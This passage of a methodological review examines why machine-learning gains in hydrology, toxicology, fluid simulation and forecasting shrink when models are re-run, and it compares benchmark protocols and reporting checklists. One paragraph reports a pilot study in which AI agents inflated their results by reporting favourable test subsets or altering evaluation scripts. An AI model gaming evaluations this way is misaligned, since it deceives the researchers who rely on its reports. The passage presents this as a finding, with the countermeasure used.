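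In *The Great Lakes Runoff Intercomparison Project Phase 4*, Mai, Shen and colleagues (2022) had the groups set up their models afresh. Thirteen models, one of them an LSTM, used the same weather data, geophysical data and description of the river network, and were tested at the same gauges across a million square kilometres of the US and Canada. The LSTM predicted streamflow best in every experiment, even at gauges and in years not used for calibration. Models calibrated separately for each gauge did well at those gauges but worse at others.

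This is probably the best evidence in the field that a machine-learning gain can hold up in a fair test, but it covers only streamflow. *The Great Lakes Runoff Intercomparison Project Phase 4* also ranked the models on evaporation, soil moisture and snow together with streamflow, and three traditional models did well overall in that comparison. It didn't include the LSTM, because the LSTM's developers had not set it up to predict the other three quantities.

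### Transformers against the LSTM

Transformers use a mechanism called attention to relate the days of a record to one another. Published comparisons disagree on whether they predict water better than LSTMs. *From RNNs to Transformers* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) cites one study in which Transformers were 9% more accurate than LSTMs for springs in limestone areas, and another in which the standard Transformer performed worse than the LSTM.

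They therefore put 11 attention models, an LSTM and a simple linear model into one framework with five shared datasets. They ran nine of the attention models on the basic task of predicting today's value from a year of inputs, and left out the other two because they were too slow to train on many basins. The scores are KGE values.

| Dataset | LSTM | LSTM's lead over the best attention model |
|---|---|---|
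| River flow, 531 CAMELS basins | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| River flow, 3,434 basins worldwide | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The LSTM also did best on soil moisture, at 0.71, but one attention model scored slightly higher on snow, at 0.88. The second-best model also varied between datasets. When Liu and colleagues changed the task, so that models received recent observations or had to extrapolate from past values alone, the attention models gradually overtook the LSTM. The choice of task could therefore determine which side of the debate a paper supports.

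Models tested on the same data may still have been tuned unequally. Hydrologists have been refining LSTM settings on CAMELS for years, while most of the attention models come from other fields, so some of the 0.07 difference may reflect hydrologists' greater experience with LSTMs.

*Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* has the opposite imbalance. It compares the LSTM with the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which places an attention layer on top of an LSTM. The team trained each network ten times from different random starting weights, using the 531 basins, all three weather products and the usual years. They searched for the best TFT settings but do not describe a new search for the LSTM.

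| | LSTM | TFT |
|---|---|---|
| Median NSE, average of ten networks' predictions | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Median NSE, best single network | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| Median KGE, average of ten networks' predictions | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| Median KGE, best single network | 0.789 | 0.785 |

The "best" network is the one that scored highest on separate validation data. Averaging ten networks raises NSE by 0.028 for the LSTM and 0.023 for the TFT, roughly four times the largest NSE gap between the two architectures. Someone who compared an averaged TFT with a single LSTM would find the TFT ahead by 0.029, while someone who compared an averaged LSTM with a single TFT would find the LSTM ahead by 0.022. Either comparison could mislead readers even if the paper fully described its data, split and metric.

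According to the paper's summary, the TFT slightly outperforms the LSTM, but a lead of 0.001 after extra tuning is a tie. The LSTM's score of 0.820 closely reproduces the 0.821 that Kratzert and colleagues had published for the same setup. The two transformer studies may also be compatible, because the TFT keeps the LSTM's running memory, while the attention models that trail the LSTM on CAMELS have none.

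### A ranking that depends on the split

In *Cross-dataset benchmarking of machine learning models for marine and atmospheric environmental prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on seven datasets, including chlorophyll in seawater, wind speed, algal toxins and water depth. They did not re-run published models, so their results can't show whether any particular earlier gain would remain. But for each dataset, they used the same cleaning and data split for every model they ran on it, and searched for each model's settings. The LSTM performed best on three datasets, XGBoost on two and random forests on two.

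On one dataset of chlorophyll and water measurements, the team changed only how it chose the test set. The usual rule was to test on the latest 15% of records, and the alternative was to draw the test records at random.

| Model | R², latest records | R², random records |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.458 | 0.673 |
| Random forest | −0.354 | 0.548 |
| XGBoost | −0.592 | 0.861 |

XGBoost went from far worse than a constant prediction to first place. The data, inputs, target and metric stayed the same, so the split caused the reversal. This is presumably because a random split leaves close neighbours of each test record in the training data. If one group had published the XGBoost score from the right-hand column and another had published the LSTM score from the middle column, XGBoost would have appeared better by 0.40, even though the LSTM was better at predicting future conditions.

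On the four datasets in this benchmark where a tree method won, the other tree method scored only 0.002 to 0.021 lower, and each gap was smaller than the margin of error of the winner's score. The shared tuning procedure may also have left all the models equally under-tuned. The best R² for daily wind speed was 0.51, although the inputs include the eastward and northward components of the wind, which determine its speed at any moment. Averaging over a day loosens that relationship, but 0.51 still seems low.

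### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The largest gains lost in re-runs come from physics. A standard fluid solver divides space into cells and applies the equations of motion step by step. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed this work in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* and found 82 papers that compared speed with a standard solver, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

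McGreivy and Hakim then applied two rules to those 76 papers. Each paper had to compare its method with a standard solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run much faster if a rougher answer is good enough. The standard solver also had to be efficient for the problem. Sixty papers broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

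For ten papers, they also replaced the baseline with a stronger one. Eight of the ten results were:

| Problem | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
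| Two-dimensional flow | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| One-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find the pressure in a flow | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the other two papers, machine learning was about 1,000 times slower. So three gains shrank and seven disappeared. A sevenfold speed-up is still useful, and the first row shows how a number can be inflated without anyone faking it. The original solver used a grid of 64 by 64 cells, while McGreivy and Hakim used a grid of 7 by 7 with a more detailed description of the flow inside each cell.

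Four of the ten papers broke the first rule by comparing a rough answer with a precise one, which is a mismatch of configurations. At least six broke the second by choosing an inefficient solver, which is equivalent to under-tuning a baseline. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, far more than ordinary variation between runs would explain.

Seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole literature, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers with simple geometries, in an area where they knew which solvers were fast. More complicated problems may have fewer good alternatives to machine learning.

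They also found signs that unfavourable comparisons go unreported. They examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers in the area know to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only seven reported the relative speed, whereas 61 of the 76 papers with a favourable result put it in the abstract. Published gains are therefore selected for being large, and would tend to shrink on a re-run even if every paper had used a fair baseline.

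River-flow research seems to have avoided the worst of the weak-baseline problem, plausibly because researchers share their simulations. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers who don't know the specialist methods and partly on specialists who publish few benchmarks of those methods. In river-flow research, newcomers can download calibrated simulations from the people who know the models best.

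### Long-term forecasting

Long-term time-series forecasting means predicting many future values of a series, such as electricity demand or the weather, from its past. Researchers have published a long run of architectures for this task, each apparently better than the last. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tested leading models by training more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the experimental setup or the metric undermined the belief that the newest models were the best. Unlike in the fluid results, where a particular better method replaced the supposed winner, no model was consistently best.

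One such choice is the lookback window, the number of past values a model receives. Researchers compare most methods using a window of 96 steps, according to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which criticizes this as unfair and plots how errors on a weather dataset change with the window. A model that needs a long history may rank below others at 96 steps but above them at 500. Authors may treat the window as a property of the model, although it is an input choice. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues more broadly that researchers dismiss such differences as implementation details and so can't tell which part of a model improved the score.

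### Published scores beside re-runs

AI agents, language models that write code and run experiments by themselves, now also try to improve scientific models. To measure their progress, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, first had to re-run the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. In 14 cases, the new score matched the published one apart from run-to-run noise. In the other six, they changed something:

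| Task | Published | Re-run | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest carbon (CarbonGlobe), RMSE | 0.571 | 0.604 | no model selection on the test set; 10% less training data |
| Activity of DNA (DART-Eval), rank correlation | 0.515 | 0.544 | training adjusts the whole network instead of a small add-on |
| Crop types (GEO-Bench-2), overlap score | 43.10 | 45.90 | new training code with more careful tuning |
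| Terraced fields (GTPBD), overlap score | 57.16 | 69.87 | missing test images; new training code |
| Minerals (LITHOS), F1 score | 43.20 | 42.20 | one test round instead of two; less training data |
| Molecules (MassSpecGym), hit rate | 14.64 | 16.14 | model selection by hit rate instead of training objective |

Lower is better for RMSE, and higher is better for the other metrics. Zhong and colleagues first rejected many candidate benchmarks, some for reproducibility failures, and then admitted a benchmark only if they could reproduce its main number closely enough or explain the difference. The 14 matches therefore don't show that 70% of published results can be reproduced.

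Re-running the published models under the same conditions can change an agent's apparent gain. On crop types, OpenAI's Codex scored 44.60, which beats the published baseline of 43.10 but falls short of the better-tuned re-run at 45.90. On DNA activity, Codex scored 0.547, which is 0.032 above the published baseline but only 0.003 above the re-run. On forest carbon, the re-run made the gain larger. Claude Opus reduced the error to 0.515, an improvement of 0.056 on the published figure and 0.089 on the re-run. The published forest-carbon model had an unfair advantage because it was selected using the test set, though it also had more training data.

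Other gains remained clear against the re-run baselines. On crop types, Claude Sonnet scored 51.02, well above both baselines, and at least one of the four agents beat the re-run baseline on every benchmark.

### A map with its hardest regions missing

The terraced-field benchmark, in which models outline terraced fields in satellite images, has by far the largest discrepancy. The score, mean intersection over union, is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100. Because of Google Earth's licensing, the released test set is only 89.8% complete and has no images for South Africa, Brazil, Morocco, Nigeria or Tunisia. Zhong and colleagues say that these missing regions have the most difficult terrain and that their absence raised the score by roughly ten points, although the difference in their table is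 12.7 points.

Some arithmetic suggests that the missing images aren't the whole explanation. If the score were a simple average over test images and the model scored zero on all the missing ones, the score on the full test set would be

$$0.898 \times 69.87 + 0.102 \times 0 \approx 62.7$$

The missing images could then account for at most 7.1 points. If the score instead pools all the pixels, errors lower it more. With two equally common classes, getting every missing pixel wrong would lower the score to about 58.6, still above the published 57.16. A very uneven mix of classes could lower it further, but it's hard to believe that a model that does well elsewhere would get nearly everything wrong in five countries.

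The training code could also explain the difference. The original release contained only evaluation code, so Zhong and colleagues wrote a training script from the description in the paper, and theirs may have worked better. Scoring the original model's predictions on the remaining 89.8% of the test set would separate the two causes. If the original model scored about 67, the missing regions would explain most of the difference.

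Comparing scores from mismatched configurations can exaggerate progress. Claude Sonnet scored 73.68 on the reduced test set, 16.5 points above the published score, but only 3.8 of those points came from the agent's work. The other 12.7 came from the changed test and baseline.

### Tuning and luck in the agents' gains

Zhong and colleagues also ran two checks that are rare in this literature. They repeated the whole Claude Opus run three more times on six benchmarks, and in a separate run they let the agent change only hyperparameters, not the architecture or training objective. The figures are percentage improvements over the re-run baseline.

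| Benchmark | Had the original authors tuned the baseline? | Four unrestricted runs | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | yes | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | yes | 10.7 to 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | yes | 44.3 to 47.6 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | yes | 29.4 to 65.3 | 4.6 |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | no | 5.8 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | no | 7.1 to 7.8 | 3.5 |

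Tuning alone recovered nearly half of the agent's gain on the two benchmarks where the original authors had used fixed settings, but about a tenth or less where they had already tuned the baseline, except on ATAT, where the gain was too small to calculate a meaningful share. This pattern is consistent with under-tuned baselines inflating reported gains, although two untuned benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

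On the power-grid benchmark, the agent found an effective new training objective in two of the four runs. With the same agent, data and instructions, a paper based on one run could have reported an improvement of either 65% or 29%. The Mars result was much more stable because the agent replaced an old image-recognition network with a stronger one in every run. Small gains deserve more suspicion. The best of the four agents improved the astronomy baseline by 1.5%, but picking the best of four scores favours lucky runs, and repeated runs of a single agent on this benchmark differed by more than a percentage point.

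An agent's own report of a gain is even weaker evidence. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the code and data for 12 tasks as originally released. In five of the tasks, the agents inflated the result, for instance by reporting only a favourable part of the test set or by changing the evaluation script. Audits found no further inflation after the researchers withheld the test data from the agents and had a separate agent compute the score.

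### Which causes each study can separate

| Study | Configuration | Tuning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratzert's collection | same weather data and years | each group calibrated its own model | not measured |
| Mai and colleagues | same data and gauges | each group set up its own model | not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | same data within each task | not separated from the model | not separated from the model |
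| *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* | same | new search for one model only | ten runs per model |
| Zhou and colleagues | effect of the split isolated | same search procedure | margins of error from the test data |
| McGreivy and Hakim | accuracy matched | stronger baseline substituted | too small to matter |
| Zhong and colleagues | changes documented, sometimes two at once | tuning-only runs on six benchmarks | four runs on six benchmarks |

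Margins of error from test data and from repeated training measure different kinds of chance variation. Zhou and colleagues' margins show how much a score might vary with other test records, but not how much it would vary if they trained the same network again. The ten runs in the TFT study show the variation from training, but not from the choice of test years.

Comparing a model with a collection of expert simulations is useful for showing that a gain is real, but less useful for explaining it. If the LSTM beats all nine calibrated versions of traditional models, one group's poor calibration can't explain the gain. But the LSTM learns from hundreds of basins at once, while the groups calibrated most of the traditional versions on one basin at a time. The gain may come from training on many basins together as much as from the network itself.

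### When a re-run fails or never starts

A failed re-run doesn't necessarily count against the original study. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) gave AI agents 93 experiments to reproduce from published papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best of ten agent setups fully reproduced 13, and all ten failed on 71. Domain experts had successfully run every experiment with the same software before adding it to the benchmark, so the failures reflect the agents' limits. A human newcomer to one of these fields might fail for similar reasons. Evidence that a gain has disappeared is more convincing if the people who re-ran the model can first obtain the original score under the original conditions.

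Many papers don't give enough information for others to re-run their models under the same conditions. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Almost half gave too little information to be reproduced easily. The audit found 427 problems of design or reporting, and only one paper had none. Destefanis and colleagues did not re-run the experiments, so they can't say how many of the reported gains were real. But they cite an earlier meta-analysis of the same field, which found that the research team was a major source of variation in the results.

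## Protocols proposed to make results comparable

To reduce the need for re-runs, several groups have proposed ways to make results comparable from the start. Some publish a shared dataset, some offer software that splits any dataset by the same rule, and some list what researchers should report.

### What each proposal fixes

Three of the proposals are shared datasets. ADORE (Schür and colleagues) covers the toxicity of chemicals to fish, crustaceans and algae. *Caravan* (Kratzert, Nearing and colleagues, 2023) merges seven collections of river data from around the world. *AQ-Bench* (Betancourt, Stomberg and colleagues, 2021) contains ozone records from 5,577 air-quality stations.

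The other three protocols apply to any kind of data. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) presents software that selects a deliberately difficult test set. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a 32-item checklist for papers that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Croissant is a file format for describing a dataset in a way that software can read.

| Choice | ADORE | Caravan | AQ-Bench | BenchMake | REFORMS | Croissant |
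|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | fixed | fixed within a version | fixed | free | report | describe |
| Cleaning | fixed | units and time zones fixed | mostly fixed | free | report | free |
| Inputs | choose from a list | choose from a list | choose from a list | free | report and justify | describe |
| Target | lethal or effective concentration, by mass or by molecule | daily flow | 15 ozone statistics | free | define | describe |
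| Split | one recommended, others supplied | free | fixed | computed from the inputs | report | can be recorded |
| Metric | free | free | mean R² over the targets | free | report and justify | free |
| Baseline | four models, in a later study | none | three models | none | justify | free |
| Code | prepares the data | adds new basins | runs the baselines | makes the split | share | free |

Only AQ-Bench specifies nearly the whole study configuration. REFORMS specifies none of it, so two teams can both complete its checklist and still report scores that aren't comparable, but a reader can at least see why.

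### From raw toxicity records to ADORE

ADORE starts from ECOTOX, a database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The September 2022 release contained over 1.1 million entries on more than 12,000 chemicals. Schür and colleagues reduced it in five steps:

1. They kept fish, crustaceans and algae, which account for 41% of the entries.
2. They kept tests of death or its nearest equivalent, such as immobility in crustaceans and reduced growth in algae, after 24, 48, 72 or 96 hours. They left out tests on eggs, embryos and isolated cells.
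3. They dropped results that gave only an upper or lower limit. Where a record gave a range, they used the average of its two ends if these were within a factor of ten.
4. They converted the units and checked extreme values against the original papers. Some water temperatures had a misplaced decimal point, and one experiment had delivered the chemical in orange juice.
5. They added properties of the chemicals and species, then dropped the rows for which any were missing.

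The last step in building ADORE kept only species with entries in a database of body size, lifespan and similar traits, which removed about half of the remaining data. Only 270 of the 1,690 remaining species had entries. The decision to offer these traits as extra model inputs therefore determined which species and chemicals the dataset covers. The final dataset has 33,448 results for 203 species and 2,408 chemicals. Most of the chemicals are organic, so a good score on ADORE is weak evidence that a model can predict the toxicity of metals.

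Researchers can choose among 11 prediction tasks, which Schür and colleagues call challenges. Some cover a single species, such as rainbow trout. In the two most ambitious, a model trains on data from crustaceans and algae and predicts toxicity to fish, for either the same chemicals or different ones. If these predictions worked, laboratories could test fewer fish.

Most ADORE challenges come with 11 splits. For the recommended one, Schür and colleagues ranked the chemicals by how often laboratories had tested them, put the first five in the training set and the sixth in the test set, and repeated this pattern down the list. Both sets therefore contain a mix of often-tested and rarely tested chemicals. There are about a hundred combinations of challenge and split, so naming ADORE alone doesn't identify the test.

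Schür and colleagues advise against ADORE's random split but supply it anyway, and it has been useful for interpreting older work. Zubrod and colleagues, who split their data at random, had reported an RMSE of 0.54 for the toxicity of pesticides to fish. Gasser and colleagues got similar results with ADORE's random split, but a much worse RMSE of 0.9 when they split the data by chemical. The older model therefore probably has no real advantage, although the two studies also differ in their chemicals and in how they treated repeated tests.

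ADORE makes it easy to meet the first three of the five toxicity criteria, but it does not specify the metric. Gasser and colleagues' best RMSE on the test set was 0.927 when every test result counted equally and 0.845 when every chemical did. XGBoost was the best model in the first case and a random forest in the second. If two groups reported these figures for the same data and split, a reader might mistake the difference for progress.

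### Caravan and AQ-Bench

Caravan standardizes the inputs to a river model but, unlike AQ-Bench, leaves the test to the user. The first release contained 6,830 basins, all between 100 and 2,000 km², including 482 from the American CAMELS dataset. Every basin has weather data from ERA5-Land and catchment properties from one global atlas. Anyone with a basin's outline and flow record can add that basin by running the same code on a free cloud service.

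ERA5-Land gives hourly values, so Kratzert and colleagues could add them up over each gauge's local day. This avoids one common cause of the date shifts between daily rainfall products. They used ERA5-Land even though it is often less accurate than local products, because only a global product allows comparisons between continents. Clerc-Schwarzenbach and colleagues found that a traditional river model fit worse with ERA5-Land in most basins. They recommend adding the original CAMELS weather data to Caravan, or at least warning users about the loss of quality. Adding the data seems better, since a study of one country does not need uniform global inputs.

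Users of AQ-Bench predict long-term ozone statistics from fixed properties of a site, such as altitude, nearby population and brightness at night. Betancourt and colleagues grouped stations less than 50 km apart and assigned whole groups to the training, validation or test set (60%, 20% and 20%). They broke up the largest groups to give the three sets similar distributions, so some test stations in densely monitored regions may still have close neighbours in the training set.

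They also fixed the metric as the mean R² over 15 ozone statistics, two of which count the days in a year when ozone exceeded a threshold.

| | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean R², all 15 statistics | 0.494 | 0.482 |
| Mean R², without the two counts of high-ozone days | 0.535 | 0.584 |
| R², days above 100 parts per billion | 0.125 | −0.666 |

The random forest was better on the other 13 statistics but lost overall because of one very poor result. Agreeing on a metric makes scores comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the ranking matches what users need.

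SoMoBench, the soil-moisture benchmark, was still in preparation when O presented it in March 2026. The plan includes four levels of input. The first is climatology, and the second is current weather. The third adds the previous seven days of weather, and the fourth adds ground surface temperature and upper-soil moisture. Reporting a score at each level would show how much of a model's accuracy comes from inputs that are close to the answer.

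### How BenchMake chooses a test set

Many scientific datasets have no official split, and Barnard designed BenchMake to create one for any of them. The user supplies a table *X* of inputs, with *m* rows and *n* columns, and decides on a number *k* of test cases. The program then takes these steps:

1. It computes a short code from the contents of each row and sorts the rows by these codes, so their original order doesn't matter.
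2. It rescales every column to run from 0 to 1.
3. It looks for two tables without negative numbers, *W* (*m* by *k*) and *H* (*k* by *n*), whose product is as close as possible to the data:

$$X \approx W H$$

4. It treats each row of *H* as an archetype, an artificial case with extreme or characteristic values, and measures the distance from every real row *i* to every archetype *j*:

$$D(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{n}(X_{il} - H_{jl})^2}$$

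5. For each archetype in turn, it moves the nearest unused row to the test set. The rows left over become the training set.

Barnard tried BenchMake on ten public datasets, including house prices, chest X-rays and molecules. On eight of them, BenchMake's training and test sets differed more than those from an existing or random split, by most of seven statistical measures. On the other two, both lists of molecules written as text, the splits were practically indistinguishable. Untuned random forests scored worse on BenchMake's test sets for eight of the ten datasets.

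BenchMake may split the same data differently from one run to the next, although Barnard describes it as deterministic. The published algorithm starts with random numbers in the matrices *W* and *H*, and the final result can depend on them. For example, one of the test datasets has 1,000 rows, 20 columns and 200 test cases. Twenty archetypes, each with a 1 in one column and 0 elsewhere, would reproduce the data exactly, so with 200 archetypes, one for each test case, there are infinitely many exact solutions. Fixing the random seed would help, but it is safest to publish the row numbers of the test set, which BenchMake can list.

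Barnard also argues that BenchMake avoids data leakage because it never uses the target. This rules out only one kind of leakage. ADORE contains 96 tests of the pesticide trichlorfon on rainbow trout under the same recorded conditions. If BenchMake moved one of them to the test set, most of the other 95 could stay in the training set with identical inputs. Neighbouring days in river records would cause a similar problem. Researchers could avoid this by using BenchMake to split the data by whole chemicals or basins.

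### Does a deliberately hard test represent real use?

Barnard considers a data split successful when the training and test sets differ greatly, while Betancourt and colleagues tried to make the two sets similar. Which approach is better depends on how often a model will face hard cases in practice.

Suppose model A has a mean squared error of 1 on ordinary cases and 9 on extreme ones, while model B has errors of 1.5 and 4. On a test set made up only of extreme cases, B wins easily. If a fraction *p* of the cases in real use are extreme, the average errors are

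$$\text{MSE}_A = 1 + 8p, \qquad \text{MSE}_B = 1.5 + 2.5p$$

A is better when *p* is below 9%. At 5%, A's error is 1.40 and B's is about 1.63, so a user who trusted the hard test would choose the wrong model. The hard test also exaggerates both models' errors on extreme cases, because it removes those cases from the training data, whereas a finished model would be trained on them.

A hard test is appropriate when the future is likely to differ from the past. O describes an earlier experiment in which several river models were trained on a wet period and then predicted flow in drier years. The LSTM lost accuracy faster than the traditional models, and training it on more varied conditions reduced this drop in accuracy. An ordinary split would probably have missed this weakness. Water managers expect to face dry years, but nobody may ever need a prediction for BenchMake's hard cases, which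 are rows with unusual combinations of inputs. For the same reason, a score on the warmest towers in FLUXtrapolation is easier to interpret than a score on BenchMake's archetypes.

Reporting the scores from both kinds of test separately is the most informative option. Users can then weight the two scores by how often they expect extreme cases.

### The REFORMS checklist, filled in for the fish study

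Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the REFORMS items, and *Science Advances* published the final version in 2024. Gasser and colleagues attached a completed copy, *REFORMS Checklist for reporting ML-based science* (2024), to their study of fish mortality. It has the same eight modules as the original.

| Module | What authors must report | Answer for the fish study |
|---|---|---|
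| Study goals | the population that the claim is about; why they used machine learning | the chemicals and species in the dataset |
| Computational reproducibility | data, code, computer, instructions, a script that reproduces everything | all except the script; running everything takes two to three weeks |
| Data quality | sources, sample size, definition of the target, whether the data are representative | 26,114 results; logarithm of the lethal concentration |
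| Preprocessing | excluded data, impossible values, transformations | mostly a reference to the ADORE paper; not every entry checked |
| Modeling | models, split, selection, tuning, baselines | four models; split by chemical; settings chosen on the training data |
| Data leakage | separation of training and test data, dependent samples, unsuitable inputs | chemicals separated, species not |
| Metrics and uncertainty | choice of metric, margins of error, statistical tests | RMSE, mean absolute error and R²; no margins of error or tests |
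| Generalizability | evidence from other data, situations where the findings won't hold | no outside test; not valid for very different fish or chemicals |

The admissions are the most useful part. Without margins of error, readers can't tell whether small differences between the models are more than chance. Gasser and colleagues also explain that they skipped a test on outside data because they were "not happy with the results" on their own data. Authors rarely put such a reason in writing, and Gasser and colleagues might not have done so if they hadn't been asked.

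An author can also complete a checklist item without settling the issue it raises. REFORMS distinguishes the population a claim is about from the data used to study it, and requires authors to justify using the data to represent the population. If an author defines the population as the chemicals in the dataset, the data represent it automatically, but a regulator wants to know about chemicals outside the dataset.

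Gasser and colleagues also completed the checklist from *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, an earlier survey, and answered that the dataset has no duplicates. This is true if a duplicate means the same record entered twice, but ADORE has many repeated tests with identical inputs. These are harmless in this study because the data are split by chemical, but a reader who saw only the checklist answer might conclude that a random split would be safe too.

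### What Croissant adds

A person has to read a REFORMS checklist, and several answers in the fish example refer the reader to another paper. Croissant, a format introduced in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, makes part of this information readable by software. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and lists its files, version, licence and columns. It can also record which rows belong to the training and test sets, and include checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file.

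If two studies published the Croissant files for the data they used, a program could check in seconds whether they had started from the same data files. This would catch mismatches that readers could easily miss, such as two versions of a dataset with the same name. It wouldn't reveal differences in filtering, tuning or metrics, because the format doesn't cover what researchers do after loading the data, so it can supplement a checklist but not replace one.

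### Use and effects

Journals and conferences have begun to require such tools. JMIR Publications, a medical publisher, has adopted the *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* for all its journals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has used a reproducibility checklist since 2019 and began requiring Croissant files for new datasets in 2025. Without a requirement, few authors may use these tools. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which 211 of 216 medical studies did not refer to any reporting standard.

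The best evidence that checklists have an effect comes from code sharing at NeurIPS. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results, according to figures that Kapoor and colleagues cite. After the conference introduced its checklist in 2019, the share rose to over 75%, although sharing remained optional. There was no comparison group, so part of the increase may reflect an existing trend.

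Sharing material also doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the results. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from one prediction contest. Even with the authors' help, they succeeded for only seven. Requiring the material before publication at least avoids relying on authors to provide it later. Researchers who requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers that promised it on request did not receive it for 93% of them.

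None of these figures measure whether checklists make results more accurate or comparable. A journal could test this by requiring the REFORMS checklist for a random subset of submissions, then having reviewers who don't know which submissions those were count cases of leakage and weak baselines in all of them.

### The case against a single protocol

If shared protocols help, it might seem best for each field to adopt one dataset, split and metric. There are three main objections.

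The best score on a public test set becomes more inflated as more models are tested on it. Schür and colleagues ask researchers to use ADORE's test set only once, at the end of a study. Even if everyone does so, the set is still used many times across the field, and singling out the best published result brings the same bias as choosing the best of many tuning runs. With 100 equally good models and independent chance effects with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best published score will on average be 0.05 too high. Chance effects tend to be correlated between models tested on the same cases, however. If the correlation is 0.9, the best-scoring model's average advantage over a typical model shrinks to about 0.016, which is still larger than many published gains.

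Early mistakes may also become permanent, because correcting them makes old scores obsolete. Caravan's potential evaporation data carried a warning about unrealistically high values from the start, but it was in a table note that users could easily miss. *GRDC-Caravan*, an extension with more gauges, had a bug that affected precipitation and three other variables at every gauge it added. Any model trained on the faulty version has to be run again before its score is comparable with newer scores.

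The most important scientific objection is that a conclusion may hold for only one configuration. The neural network in AQ-Bench beats the random forest only if the two counts of high-ozone days are included. Researchers who used only the official score might abandon random forests, even though random forests predict most of the ozone statistics better.

### New versions and hidden tests

Regular, numbered releases deal with the second objection, provided that old versions remain available. Caravan added a second estimate of potential evaporation in January 2025 and renamed the original, so authors can now state which they used. An earlier update had added 9,130 gauges in basins outside the original size limits, so which basins "all Caravan basins" refers to also depends on the version. Every release should include new runs of the main baselines. Otherwise, readers can't separate progress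 from changes in the data, a problem that arose with XGBoost between the two releases of CarbonFluxBench.

Hidden tests address the first objection. The organizers keep the target values secret, score submitted predictions, and limit the number of attempts. Environmental measurements are often already public, which makes this difficult. Anyone could look up ADORE's test chemicals in ECOTOX, for example. New measurements are a better source of secret data. Each new year of river flow data can test models submitted before that year began. ECOTOX is updated quarterly, so toxicity results added since September 2022 could be used to check whether models score as well on newer data as they did on ADORE. The newly tested chemicals may be harder or easier to predict than the old ones, so the organizers would have to run the old and new models on both sets.

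### Varying the choices on purpose

The reply to the third objection is to test models under several reasonable configurations. Gasser and colleagues tested 96 combinations of concentration unit, molecular description, data split and model. Measuring concentrations by mass or by molecule made no difference, but the split had a strong effect. A new model can therefore probably be compared with theirs if it uses different units, but not if it uses a different split.

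When two models are compared, the useful result is the range of gains, because a range of raw scores mostly reflects how hard each configuration is. In this invented example, researchers test an old and a new river model with two weather products and two test periods:

| Configuration | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| product 1, early years | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| product 1, late years | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.03 |
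| product 2, early years | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| product 2, late years | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.05 |

The old model scores between 0.55 and 0.81 and the new one between 0.58 and 0.80, so the ranges overlap almost completely. The gains show that the new model is usually, but not always, better. A paper that reported only one row could have shown anything from a clear improvement to a small loss.

This approach can require many evaluations. Two options for each of the six parts of a configuration would give 64 combinations, though changing the metric requires no new training. As with metrics, researchers should fix the list of configurations before seeing any test scores, and they should leave out invalid ones. Gasser and colleagues, for example, used the random split to show how much leakage inflates the scores, then excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

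A single official configuration is still valuable as a common reference point. It is probably best for every paper to report one score on it, along with the range of gains under a few alternative configurations.

### A procedure for comparing a new model with published ones

An author with a new model and a few published scores to beat could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the predictions are for, and choose the target, split and main metric to suit that use.
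2. Write down the six parts of the configuration for each published score, including dataset versions, and mark every mismatch with the new study.
3. Get the strongest published model running and try to reproduce its original score under its original configuration. If that fails, report the failure and don't present the later comparison as a test of the original model.
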